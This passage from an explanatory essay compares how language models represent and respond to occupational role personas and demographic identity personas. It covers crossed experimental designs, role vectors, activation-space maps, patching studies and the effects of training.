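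A weakness of the score is that it counts significant changes regardless of their size. Without a persona, GPT-4o gave away exactly $50 in the dictator game every time. Against a baseline with no variation, even a shift of a dollar or two can be statistically significant. In separate investment and sharing tasks, which measured whether choices were consistent with each other, none of the personas had a significant effect, with or without the task list.

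None of this was a mistake by the researchers, since comparing the two kinds of persona wasn't their main purpose and they took each kind of prompt from earlier published work. But it does mean that the 48.3% and 26.3% figures shouldn't be used as evidence in this argument.

A fair comparison between occupations and identities has to reduce the occupation to its name, so that "You are a mathematician" is compared with "You are an Asian person". Giving the identity a description of the same length as the occupation's would not be fair, because a mathematician can be described by the tasks of the job, while a list of core tasks for "Asian" would have to be a list of stereotypes. A further condition could give the default assistant a task list of equal length, to measure the effect of the list without any change of role.

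### Crossing the two labels

Matching the prompts removes accidental differences between them, but "mathematician" may still imply a man. To separate the effects of role and identity, a researcher has to vary them independently. Eagly and Steffen did this with people, and the same design works for a model.

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher gives a model the prompts "You are a woman", "You are a man", and each of these with "You work as a surgeon" added. The model takes the same medical exam under each of the four prompts. The researcher also collects 100 self-descriptions per prompt and counts how many mention caring for others. The numbers below are invented.

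| Prompt | Exam answers correct | Self-descriptions that mention caring |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, no role | 70% | 60% |
| Man, no role | 70% | 30% |
| Woman, surgeon | 76% | 50% |
| Man, surgeon | 76% | 40% |

A main effect is the average difference that one label makes across both versions of the other. For the self-descriptions, the calculation is

gender effect = [(60 − 30) + (50 − 40)] / 2 = 20 points

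role effect = [(50 − 60) + (40 − 30)] / 2 = 0 points

The interaction measures how much the gender gap changes when the role is present:

interaction = (50 − 40) − (60 − 30) = −20 points

On the exam, the same calculation gives a role effect of 6 points, no gender effect and no interaction. The separate effects of the two labels therefore predict the result for a woman surgeon.

The role effect of zero in the self-descriptions is misleading because being a surgeon made the woman mention caring less often and the man more often, and the two changes cancelled out. Reporting only main effects would hide the fact that the role removed two-thirds of the gender gap. Eagly and Steffen's communal ratings for employees and for people with no stated occupation show a similar pattern, with a gender effect of 0.35, a role effect of only −0.07 and an interaction of −0.86.

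The objection predicts a negative interaction of this sort. If "woman" influences the model partly by suggesting a kind of work, then naming the work should remove that part of the influence. Any gap that remains between the two surgeons doesn't depend on a guess about their job. Researchers can therefore keep the labels distinct and measure how much they overlap.

A fifth prompt, "You are a surgeon", tests how strongly the role alone implies a gender. Suppose 41% of its self-descriptions mention caring, compared with 40% for the male surgeon and 50% for the female surgeon. On this measure, the unlabelled surgeon is nine-tenths of the way from the female surgeon to the male one, which puts a number on Hughes's auxiliary trait, in this case being male. Unlike the profiles in *Generating the Modal Worker*, this method doesn't ask the model to state a gender, so it would detect an assumption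 that affects the answers even if they never mention it.

Estimating an interaction precisely takes a lot of data. With 100 self-descriptions per prompt, the standard error of the interaction in the table is 9.7 points, so −20 would be barely significant. Four times as many descriptions would halve the error. The researcher should also repeat the experiment with other occupations, because surgeons and women are only one pair. The wording and order of the two sentences should vary too. "Woman surgeon" is a marked phrase, so a model may respond as if gender were the topic.

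Prompts without a role also cause some trouble. A chat model told only "You are a woman" may keep acting as the default assistant, which is itself a role. Using a second occupation, such as accountant, in place of no role avoids this problem, but the comparison then no longer shows what the gender label does by itself.

Some labels, such as "mother", contain both a role and a gender. Researchers can't vary the two separately, so the closest they can get is to compare "mother", "father" and "parent". An interaction between role and identity isn't always a sign of bias. If researchers simulated the city Mennerick described and crossed "Italian" with "doctor" and "chemist", they should find an interaction, because the doctor's patients expected an Italian to practise differently, while the chemist's employer had no reason to care.

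## How models represent the two kinds of label

A persona changes a model's answers by changing its activations, the numbers the model computes while it reads and writes. Anyone running an open-weight model can record them and compare them under different personas. If models handle social roles and demographic identities differently, the difference might be easier to find in the activations than in the answers, which also depend on the choice of test. Most studies of these activations cover only one kind of label.

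### How to build a role vector

A model processes each token through a stack of layers. It represents the token as a vector, which is a list of numbers (4,096 in Mistral-7B) or, equivalently, a point in a space with that many dimensions. Each layer updates the vector by adding the outputs of its attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and of its MLP block, which processes each token separately.

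A role vector is the average point for one role. Lu and colleagues started from the replies they had collected for their 275 characters and dropped those that didn't show the role. They averaged the activations at a middle layer over every token of the remaining replies, and then subtracted the average of all the roles. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), which applies this recipe to honest and deceptive personas, puts it as a formula:

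v(p) = (1/|Q|) Σ pool(h(p, q, y))

ṽ(p) = v(p) − v̄

Here h is the model's activations while it gives reply y to question q as persona p, and "pool" averages them over the tokens of the reply. |Q| is the number of replies, and v̄ is the average of all the persona vectors.

Suppose activations had only three numbers, and the averages were (10, 4, 7) for a nurse, (10, 1, 3) for a pirate and (10, 4, 2) for a judge. Subtracting the mean of the three, (10, 3, 4), leaves (0, 1, 3) for the nurse, (0, −2, −1) for the pirate and (0, 1, −2) for the judge. This removes the 10 they all shared, which might reflect writing in English. Researchers usually compare two vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

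Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, instead subtracted the default assistant's activations on the same question. They built vectors for six occupational roles, including a mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law, and gave every role the same questions from all six fields. If the lawyer had been asked only about law, its vector might have reflected the topic of the questions rather than the role.

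With both methods, the vector comes from replies the model wrote in character, so it reflects what the persona talks about as well as who the persona is. For example, if a pirate persona mentions ships in every answer, its vector will partly represent ships.

### Two maps of role space

Once researchers have a vector for each role, they can look for the main ways in which roles differ. They usually use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on.

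Lu and colleagues did this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. In all three, the leading direction runs from fantastical characters, such as a bard, a ghost and a leviathan, to roles that resemble a chatbot's ordinary work, such as an evaluator, a reviewer and a consultant. The order of the roles along it is very similar across the models, with correlations above 0.92. The default assistant lies only 3% of the way in from the end of this direction, but somewhere in the middle on the other main directions. Lu and colleagues therefore interpret the leading direction as closeness to the default assistant.

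They subtracted the average activation for fully acted roles from the default assistant's average activation and called the result the Assistant Axis. Its cosine similarity with the leading direction is above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model, so the two are close but not the same. They recommend computing the axis this way in other models because it may not be the leading PCA direction in all of them.

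The axis also affects behaviour. Shifting activations slightly away from the assistant end during generation made the models more likely to take on a role completely. The test used 50 roles near the assistant end, including "lawyer". When Gemma was told to be a psychologist and asked its name, it normally offered "Dr. Lex" and explained that an AI has no real name. After the shift, it called itself Dr. Evelyn Veritas and didn't mention being an AI. Stronger shifts tended to produce a mystical, theatrical voice whatever the role.

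The other directions are harder to name. In Qwen and Llama, the next one runs roughly from collective beings, such as a hive or a swarm, to individuals, such as a teenager. Gemma's third direction is more relevant to social roles. It has an archaeologist, a collector and a composer at one end, and a teacher, a tutor and an instructor at the other. Lu and colleagues tentatively describe it as separating solitary, intellectual pursuits from interactive roles with duties to others. That is close to the duty test for a social role, but the direction appeared in only one of the three models. All of these example roles except perhaps "collector" are also occupations. The direction separates roles by how much they involve other people and does not separate roles from identities.

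A second map has a different main direction. Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Axis*, wrote a list of 75 roles at five levels of social scale, with 15 roles per level:

| Level | Examples | Average position in Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Worried parent, small shopkeeper | 0.5 |
| Group | Youth sports coach, tenant union leader | 11.1 |
| Organization | Hospital administrator, museum director | 17.3 |
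| Institution | Central bank governor, education minister | 22.6 |
| Nation or larger | Head of state, World Bank president | 23.3 |

They used the same 240 questions as Lu and colleagues and collected 1,200 replies per role. The Granularity Axis is the average vector of the top two levels minus that of the bottom two, and the positions in the table are measured along it. The middle level was not used to build the axis but still falls in the middle, which suggests that the axis tracks a graded property and not just a contrast between two extremes. The axis has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the first principal component, which accounts for 52.6% of the variation between roles in Qwen3-8B and 42.5% in Llama-3.1-8B.

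Shifting activations along this axis changes the scale of the advice. Asked how to deal with rising housing costs, Qwen3-8B suggested talking to the landlord after a strong push towards the individual end, and regulatory reform after an equally strong push the other way. Llama responded more strongly but less reliably. Even a moderate push towards the individual end turned 42.5% of its answers to general policy questions into repetitive or broken text.

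The "social scale" axis may be misnamed, because it could partly measure distress or how formally someone speaks. Eight of the 15 individual roles have a hardship or a distressed state in their names, among them the anxious patient, the overworked nurse and the tenant facing eviction. The top two levels consist of senior officials and experts, none of whom is anxious or overworked. Qin and colleagues accept that scale, authority, time horizon and formality might all have merged into one direction. Adding roles such as a contented shopkeeper and an exhausted head of state would help separate distress from scale.

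### Why the leading direction changes with the sample

The two maps are compatible, because PCA describes the variation in a particular set of points. Suppose a model's roles differ in only two independent ways, closeness to the default assistant and social scale. A researcher who samples both consultants and ghosts might find a variance of 9 for closeness and 1 for scale. The leading direction is then closeness, with 90% of the variation. Another researcher who studies the same model but samples only realistic people, from shopkeepers to presidents, might find a variance of 1 for closeness and 4 for scale. The leading direction is then scale, with 80% of the variation.

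The real lists differ in roughly this way. Lu and colleagues included ghosts, angels and sea monsters, while Qin and colleagues deliberately spread their roles over five social levels. So the figure of 52.6% reflects how the roles in that list of 75 vary, and it would probably fall if the list included a few sea monsters.

Lists of character traits give other leading directions. With 240 traits, Lu and colleagues found that the leading direction ran roughly from conscientious to impulsive. With 385 traits, *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) found that the first direction was related to intellectual competence and explained 37% of the variation, while the second was related to warmth and explained 22%. Straight directions may also be too simple a description. *PersonaManifold* (2026) argues that the points representing personas lie on a curved surface, based on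 about 2,000 mixed personas such as a conflict-averse paediatrician.

Lu and colleagues repeated their analysis on the base version of Gemma, which has had no chat training, and found nearly the same three main directions. They conclude that these directions probably come from the model's general training text. But they ran the base version on replies that the chat version had written. The base version may only have distinguished a bard's replies from a consultant's, which doesn't show how it would play either character.

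### What the role maps leave out

None of the 75 roles in the Granularity Axis study names a race, gender, religion, nationality or political party. The closest are "New Immigrant", "Grieving Widow" and "Retired Grandparent", and "Local Church Pastor" is a religious role with duties to a congregation. Among the characters at the ends of Lu and colleagues' main directions, the closest to demographic labels are a teenager and an exile. The 30 roles in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) include an elder, a parent and a prisoner, but none names a race, gender or nationality.

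We therefore can't tell from the maps whether "nurse" and "Muslim" lie in different regions. Social scale doesn't separate roles from identities, because Qin and colleagues put the overworked nurse at the same level as the grieving widow and two levels below the hospital administrator. Adding a hundred demographic labels to either list might change the leading direction again. It might then separate identities from roles, or personas that keep mentioning their background from those that don't.

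### Where an identity word takes effect

Researchers studying identities have mostly looked for where in the model a demographic word has its effect. Poonia and Jain did this with activation patching, using their 16 "student" personas and multiple-choice questions. Suppose the model gets a question right as a "good student" and wrong as an "Asian student". They run the "Asian student" prompt again, but replace one component's output with its output from the "good student" run. If the correct answer becomes more likely, that component accounts for some of the difference between the two personas.

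The measure is the change in the model's raw score for the correct answer minus the average change for all four options. If the correct answer's score rises by 0.5 and the average rises by 0.2, the result is 0.3. A replacement that raises all four scores equally gets a result of 0, because it doesn't make the model favor the correct answer over the others any more than before.

In Llama 3.2 1B, replacing the outputs of MLP layers 1 to 3 or attention layers 9 to 11 had the largest effects. In the first MLP layer, replacing the output at the identity word alone had almost as much effect as replacing it at every word. Poonia and Jain infer that the early layers turn "Asian" into a richer description of the persona, which the middle attention layers then use when the model chooses an answer. Five of the influential attention heads attended more to racial words than to other labels. This difference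 dropped sharply when the researchers replaced the early layers' activations with those from a persona such as "good student".

Replacing the activations of an "Asian" or "White" student with those of the neutral persona had a particularly large effect, and Poonia and Jain take this as a sign that the components introduce bias. The method can't show this by itself, because they used only questions that the neutral persona got right and the other persona got wrong, so moving towards the neutral persona was bound to improve the answers. On questions where only the "Asian student" was right, the same replacement would probably make the answers worse. The overall differences were also tiny. Students with negative labels gave the correct answer a probability 0.0027 lower than students with positive labels did, and the racial labels followed no clear pattern.

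The same design could test roles by keeping "Asian" and replacing "student" with "teacher".

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, looked for individual neurons that respond to race and ethnicity. Each neuron is one unit of an MLP block and adds a fixed vector to the activations in proportion to how active it is. They first trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to recognize which group a text was about. They then searched the last four MLP layers of three models for neurons whose vectors pointed the same way as the probe's.

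To interpret a neuron, the researchers listed the words that its vector makes more likely. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes Chinese surnames such as Li and Huang, and another promotes words about Jamaica, the Caribbean and jazz. In all three models, some neurons for Native Americans promote "colonial" and related words. The lists show how much besides the group's name is mixed in, including places, languages and history. The match between the words and the group isn't a finding, because the researchers kept only neurons whose words clearly matched.

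They also used hospital notes, in which staff either stated a patient's race or mentioned something associated with that race, such as needing an interpreter. For White patients, the indirect mentions led mainly to words about Russia, such as "Moscow". When the notes explicitly said a patient was White, the researchers list no words for two of the three models. This looks like markedness again, because whiteness shows up mainly when the patient is foreign.

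To test whether the neurons matter, Hu and colleagues reversed their effect while the model ran. Some biased predictions changed, but much of the bias remained. The information seems to be spread over many parts of the model, so switching off a few "race neurons" won't remove it. However, the model was reading about members of a group, not playing one, and it may process "You are a Black person" differently from "the patient is Black".

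### Readable, faithful and used

A probe that can identify a persona's group from a model's activations shows only that the information is present. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) separates three claims that people often confuse. Information about groups is readable if a probe can recover each group's opinions from the activations. It is faithful if groups with similar opinions also have similar activations. It is used if it changes the model's answers. Robbani compares readable information to a phone book, where each entry is accurate, and faithful information to a map.

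To test faithfulness, Robbani built prompts for 169 groups, each defined by two attributes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. For every pair of groups, Robbani measured how differently they answered Pew surveys, using the same Wasserstein distance as Santurkar's team, and how far apart their activations are in Mistral-7B. The faithfulness score is the rank correlation between these two sets of distances.

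If groups A, B and C have survey distances of 0.10 for A and B, 0.25 for B and C, and 0.30 for A and C, and activation distances of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.09 for the same pairs, the score is 1. The score depends only on whether both sets of distances rank the pairs in the same order, so the distances can differ in size.

Robbani computed this score at 1,089 places in the model, most of them single attention heads. With so many places, some will score well by luck. When Robbani shuffled the group labels, the best head still reached about 0.34 to 0.46 in the luckiest 5% of cases. The table therefore gives scores for heads chosen on one part of the data and tested on another.

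| Attributes that define the groups | Best single head, tested on separate data | Best layer as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.59–0.63 | 0.51 |
| Education and income | 0.58–0.63 | 0.61 |
| Religion and party | 0.50–0.52 | 0.26 |
| Race and party | 0.41–0.52 | 0.34 |
| Race and political ideology | 0.30–0.41 | 0.40 |
| Race and religion | 0.21–0.32 | 0.27 |

The last column has no such correction, which makes its results look better than they should, but single heads still do much better for religion with party. A layer's full activations add up the contributions of many components, so a signal in one head can get lost in the sum.

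One head in layer 11 scored significantly above chance for all six pairs of attributes. Some of that could come from similarity between the identity words themselves, if it happens to follow similarity of opinion. Robbani measured word similarity separately and removed its influence. The head's score stayed between 0.35 and 0.59 for five of the pairs but fell to 0.23 for race with religion, a score no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. The head therefore represents groups defined by age, party and income well, but it poorly represents groups like Black Protestants or Asian Hindus, which are closer to the "Muslim woman" kind of label.

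The model hardly uses this map. When Robbani replaced the whole identity in the prompt, the predicted answers moved by less than 2% of the model's error. They also didn't move consistently towards the new group's real answers. If a prediction is 0.30 away from the survey result, for example, changing the persona from one group to another moves it by less than 0.006. If the two groups really differ by 0.05, the model produces at most about an eighth of that difference.

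Patching gave an equally odd result. Robbani moved activations from one group's prompt to another's, one layer at a time, and found the clearest effect on answers for a pair of attributes whose map was among the least faithful. The pair with the most faithful map showed no significant effect after correction for the number of layers tested. Each test used only 12 pairs of groups and could easily have missed a modest effect, so the positive result is more informative than the null result.

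A probe on the layer 11 head gave estimates 21% to 31% closer to the surveys than the model's own answers, but it recovered almost no information about which group would agree most with a particular question. Using the probe in place of a survey would therefore give a better average than asking the model, but it would not show how the groups differ.

The 2% figure can't hold for every model. GPT-4o's Republican and Democratic personas differed greatly in the experiment by Dong's team, so the model must have used the label. Mistral-7B is far smaller, and Robbani's figure is an average over survey questions, most of which are less partisan than a list of party positions.

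Occupational roles show a similar gap between what researchers can read from a model's activations and what the model uses. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues extracted each of their role vectors 30 times. Each role's vectors were nearly identical across extractions and always closest to their own role, even for the mergers lawyer and the law professor, who would answer many questions alike. They then added a vector to the activations without giving any role in the prompt. This raised the share of coherent replies fully in role by up to 22.8 percentage points in Qwen2.5-7B. Llama-3.1-8B's vectors had passed the same tests as Qwen's, but adding them raised the share by at most 7 points, and the results were about 20 points worse than with an ordinary role prompt.

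The reverse also happened on questions outside a role's field, where replies rarely expressed the role fully but the role was still present in the activations. For example, a model playing a lawyer may explain how to cook rice as anybody would, while its activations still represent the lawyer role. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues think this is appropriate, since a job should show only faintly in an unrelated conversation.

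Robbani replaced identities in survey prompts and compared the answers with real people's, while Sampedro Mazon and colleagues added role vectors and had another model judge whether the replies sounded right. These methods differ too much for a direct comparison, so the two studies don't establish that models use roles more than identities.

### What training changes

If developers train a model to treat people equally, we might expect it to respond less to demographic labels and more to useful ones such as occupations. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence by comparing models before and after training. The study measured answers, not activations, but it changed one attribute at a time, so it could show which labels had a stronger effect because of training.

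In their test, the model chooses between two answers, A and B, and they record the log odds of A, the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. The effect of an attribute is the change in log odds when only that attribute changes. For example, if a model chooses A with probability 0.60 as a woman and 0.50 as a man, the log odds are 0.41 and 0, so the gender effect is 0.41. If training lowers the first probability to 0.55 and leaves the second unchanged, the effect falls to 0.20. Zhou and colleagues call the ratio of the new effect to the old one the gain. It is about 0.5 in this example, but they fit it over many questions at once.

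The study tested 57 attributes on three tasks (opinions, decisions and social judgments), for 171 combinations. In the first stage of OLMo-3's chat training, the model learns from example replies. This stage strengthened the attribute's effect in 157 of the combinations, but the effect of gender weakened on all three tasks. Training examples that avoid gendered assumptions might explain this, though the study doesn't identify the cause.

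The 57 attributes fall into 12 categories, including demographics and work. The reported results, including the one for gender, don't show that training weakens demographic effects and strengthens those of work. Gender accounts for three of the 14 combinations that training didn't strengthen, and the other 56 attributes together account for only 11. The size of the change also varied between categories and between models, so neither category has a fixed response to training. And a contrast between two jobs isn't the same size as a contrast between two genders, so even if there were a clear gap between the categories, researchers would need to match the contrasts carefully before using it to compare roles with identities.

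Zhou and colleagues also found that one model's pattern mostly doesn't predict another's. In OLMo-3, fitting a separate gain for each attribute and task improved predictions on new questions modestly but significantly. When they instead borrowed the pattern from a different model and adjusted only its overall strength, predictions were worse in 40 of 42 cases than with a single multiplier for all attributes and tasks. So the weakening of gender in OLMo-3 doesn't show what training does in Llama or Qwen, let alone in the much larger models most people use.

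### What a joint experiment would measure

No study seems to have compared models' activations for roles and identities as two kinds of label. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, come closest, because their personas include races as well as occupations such as psychotherapist and engineer. They gave three models posts by people seeking support and compared each persona with the neutral "person". They found three directions in the activations that raise different aspects of empathy, such as acknowledging feelings or asking questions.

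Personas substantially changed the empathy of the replies, but only about 3% of the shift in activations (measured by squared length) lay along those three directions. A random shift in a space of 4,096 dimensions would have about 0.07% there, so 3% is more than chance, but nearly all of the persona's effect on the activations lies outside the three directions. Ha and colleagues were studying empathy and averaged the figure over the personas, so it doesn't show whether a psychotherapist persona and an Asian persona shift the activations differently.

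Their calculation could be adapted to do so. A researcher would build vectors for, say, 50 occupations and 50 demographic identities, using only short names and the same questions for all of them. Some of the occupations would define a "role space", made up of all the directions in which those occupations differ from the default assistant. For any other label, the share of its shift that lies in this space is

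share = ‖Pd‖² / ‖d‖²

where d is the label's shift from the default assistant and Pd is the part of d that lies in the role space. If occupations left out of the construction had a share of 80% and identities had 75%, the two kinds of label would mostly use the same directions. If identities had 20%, the model would represent much of an identity in directions that occupations don't use. It would be worth running the calculation the other way too, since an "identity space" might contain the occupations even if the role space doesn't contain the identities.

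The experiment could also measure each label's distance from the default assistant along the Assistant Axis. "Tax lawyer" should be close. "Muslim woman" might be much further, because the default assistant has no religion or gender, or it might be nearly as close if the model keeps answering as an assistant. These distances would help separate a real difference between roles and identities from a difference in how fully the model takes on the persona.

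Crossed labels would show how the two combine. In the surgeon example from the previous section, the interaction in the activations is

[v(woman surgeon) − v(man surgeon)] − [v(woman) − v(man)]

A result near zero would mean that gender shifts the activations in the same way whether or not the persona has a job.

How activations are recorded matters as much as the labels. A persona that mentions its religion in every reply will have different activations just because the text is different. To avoid this, researchers can record the activations at the end of the prompt, before the reply begins, as Robbani did, or have the model process the same prewritten reply under every persona. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) also found that probes trained without a persona gave politically slanted ratings of truth and morality when the model played a liberal or a conservative. A probe for this experiment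 should therefore be trained and tested across many personas.

A classifier that separates the 50 occupations from the 50 identities would prove little on its own, because with thousands of activation values per label it could separate almost any two lists. Activations also distinguish a mergers lawyer from a professor of corporate law, though both are social roles. The classifier would have to work on labels it had never seen, and do better than one trained on a random division of the same hundred labels. Even then, the researcher would need to patch the activations for the job word and the gender word separately to see which changes an exam answer and which changes a self-description.
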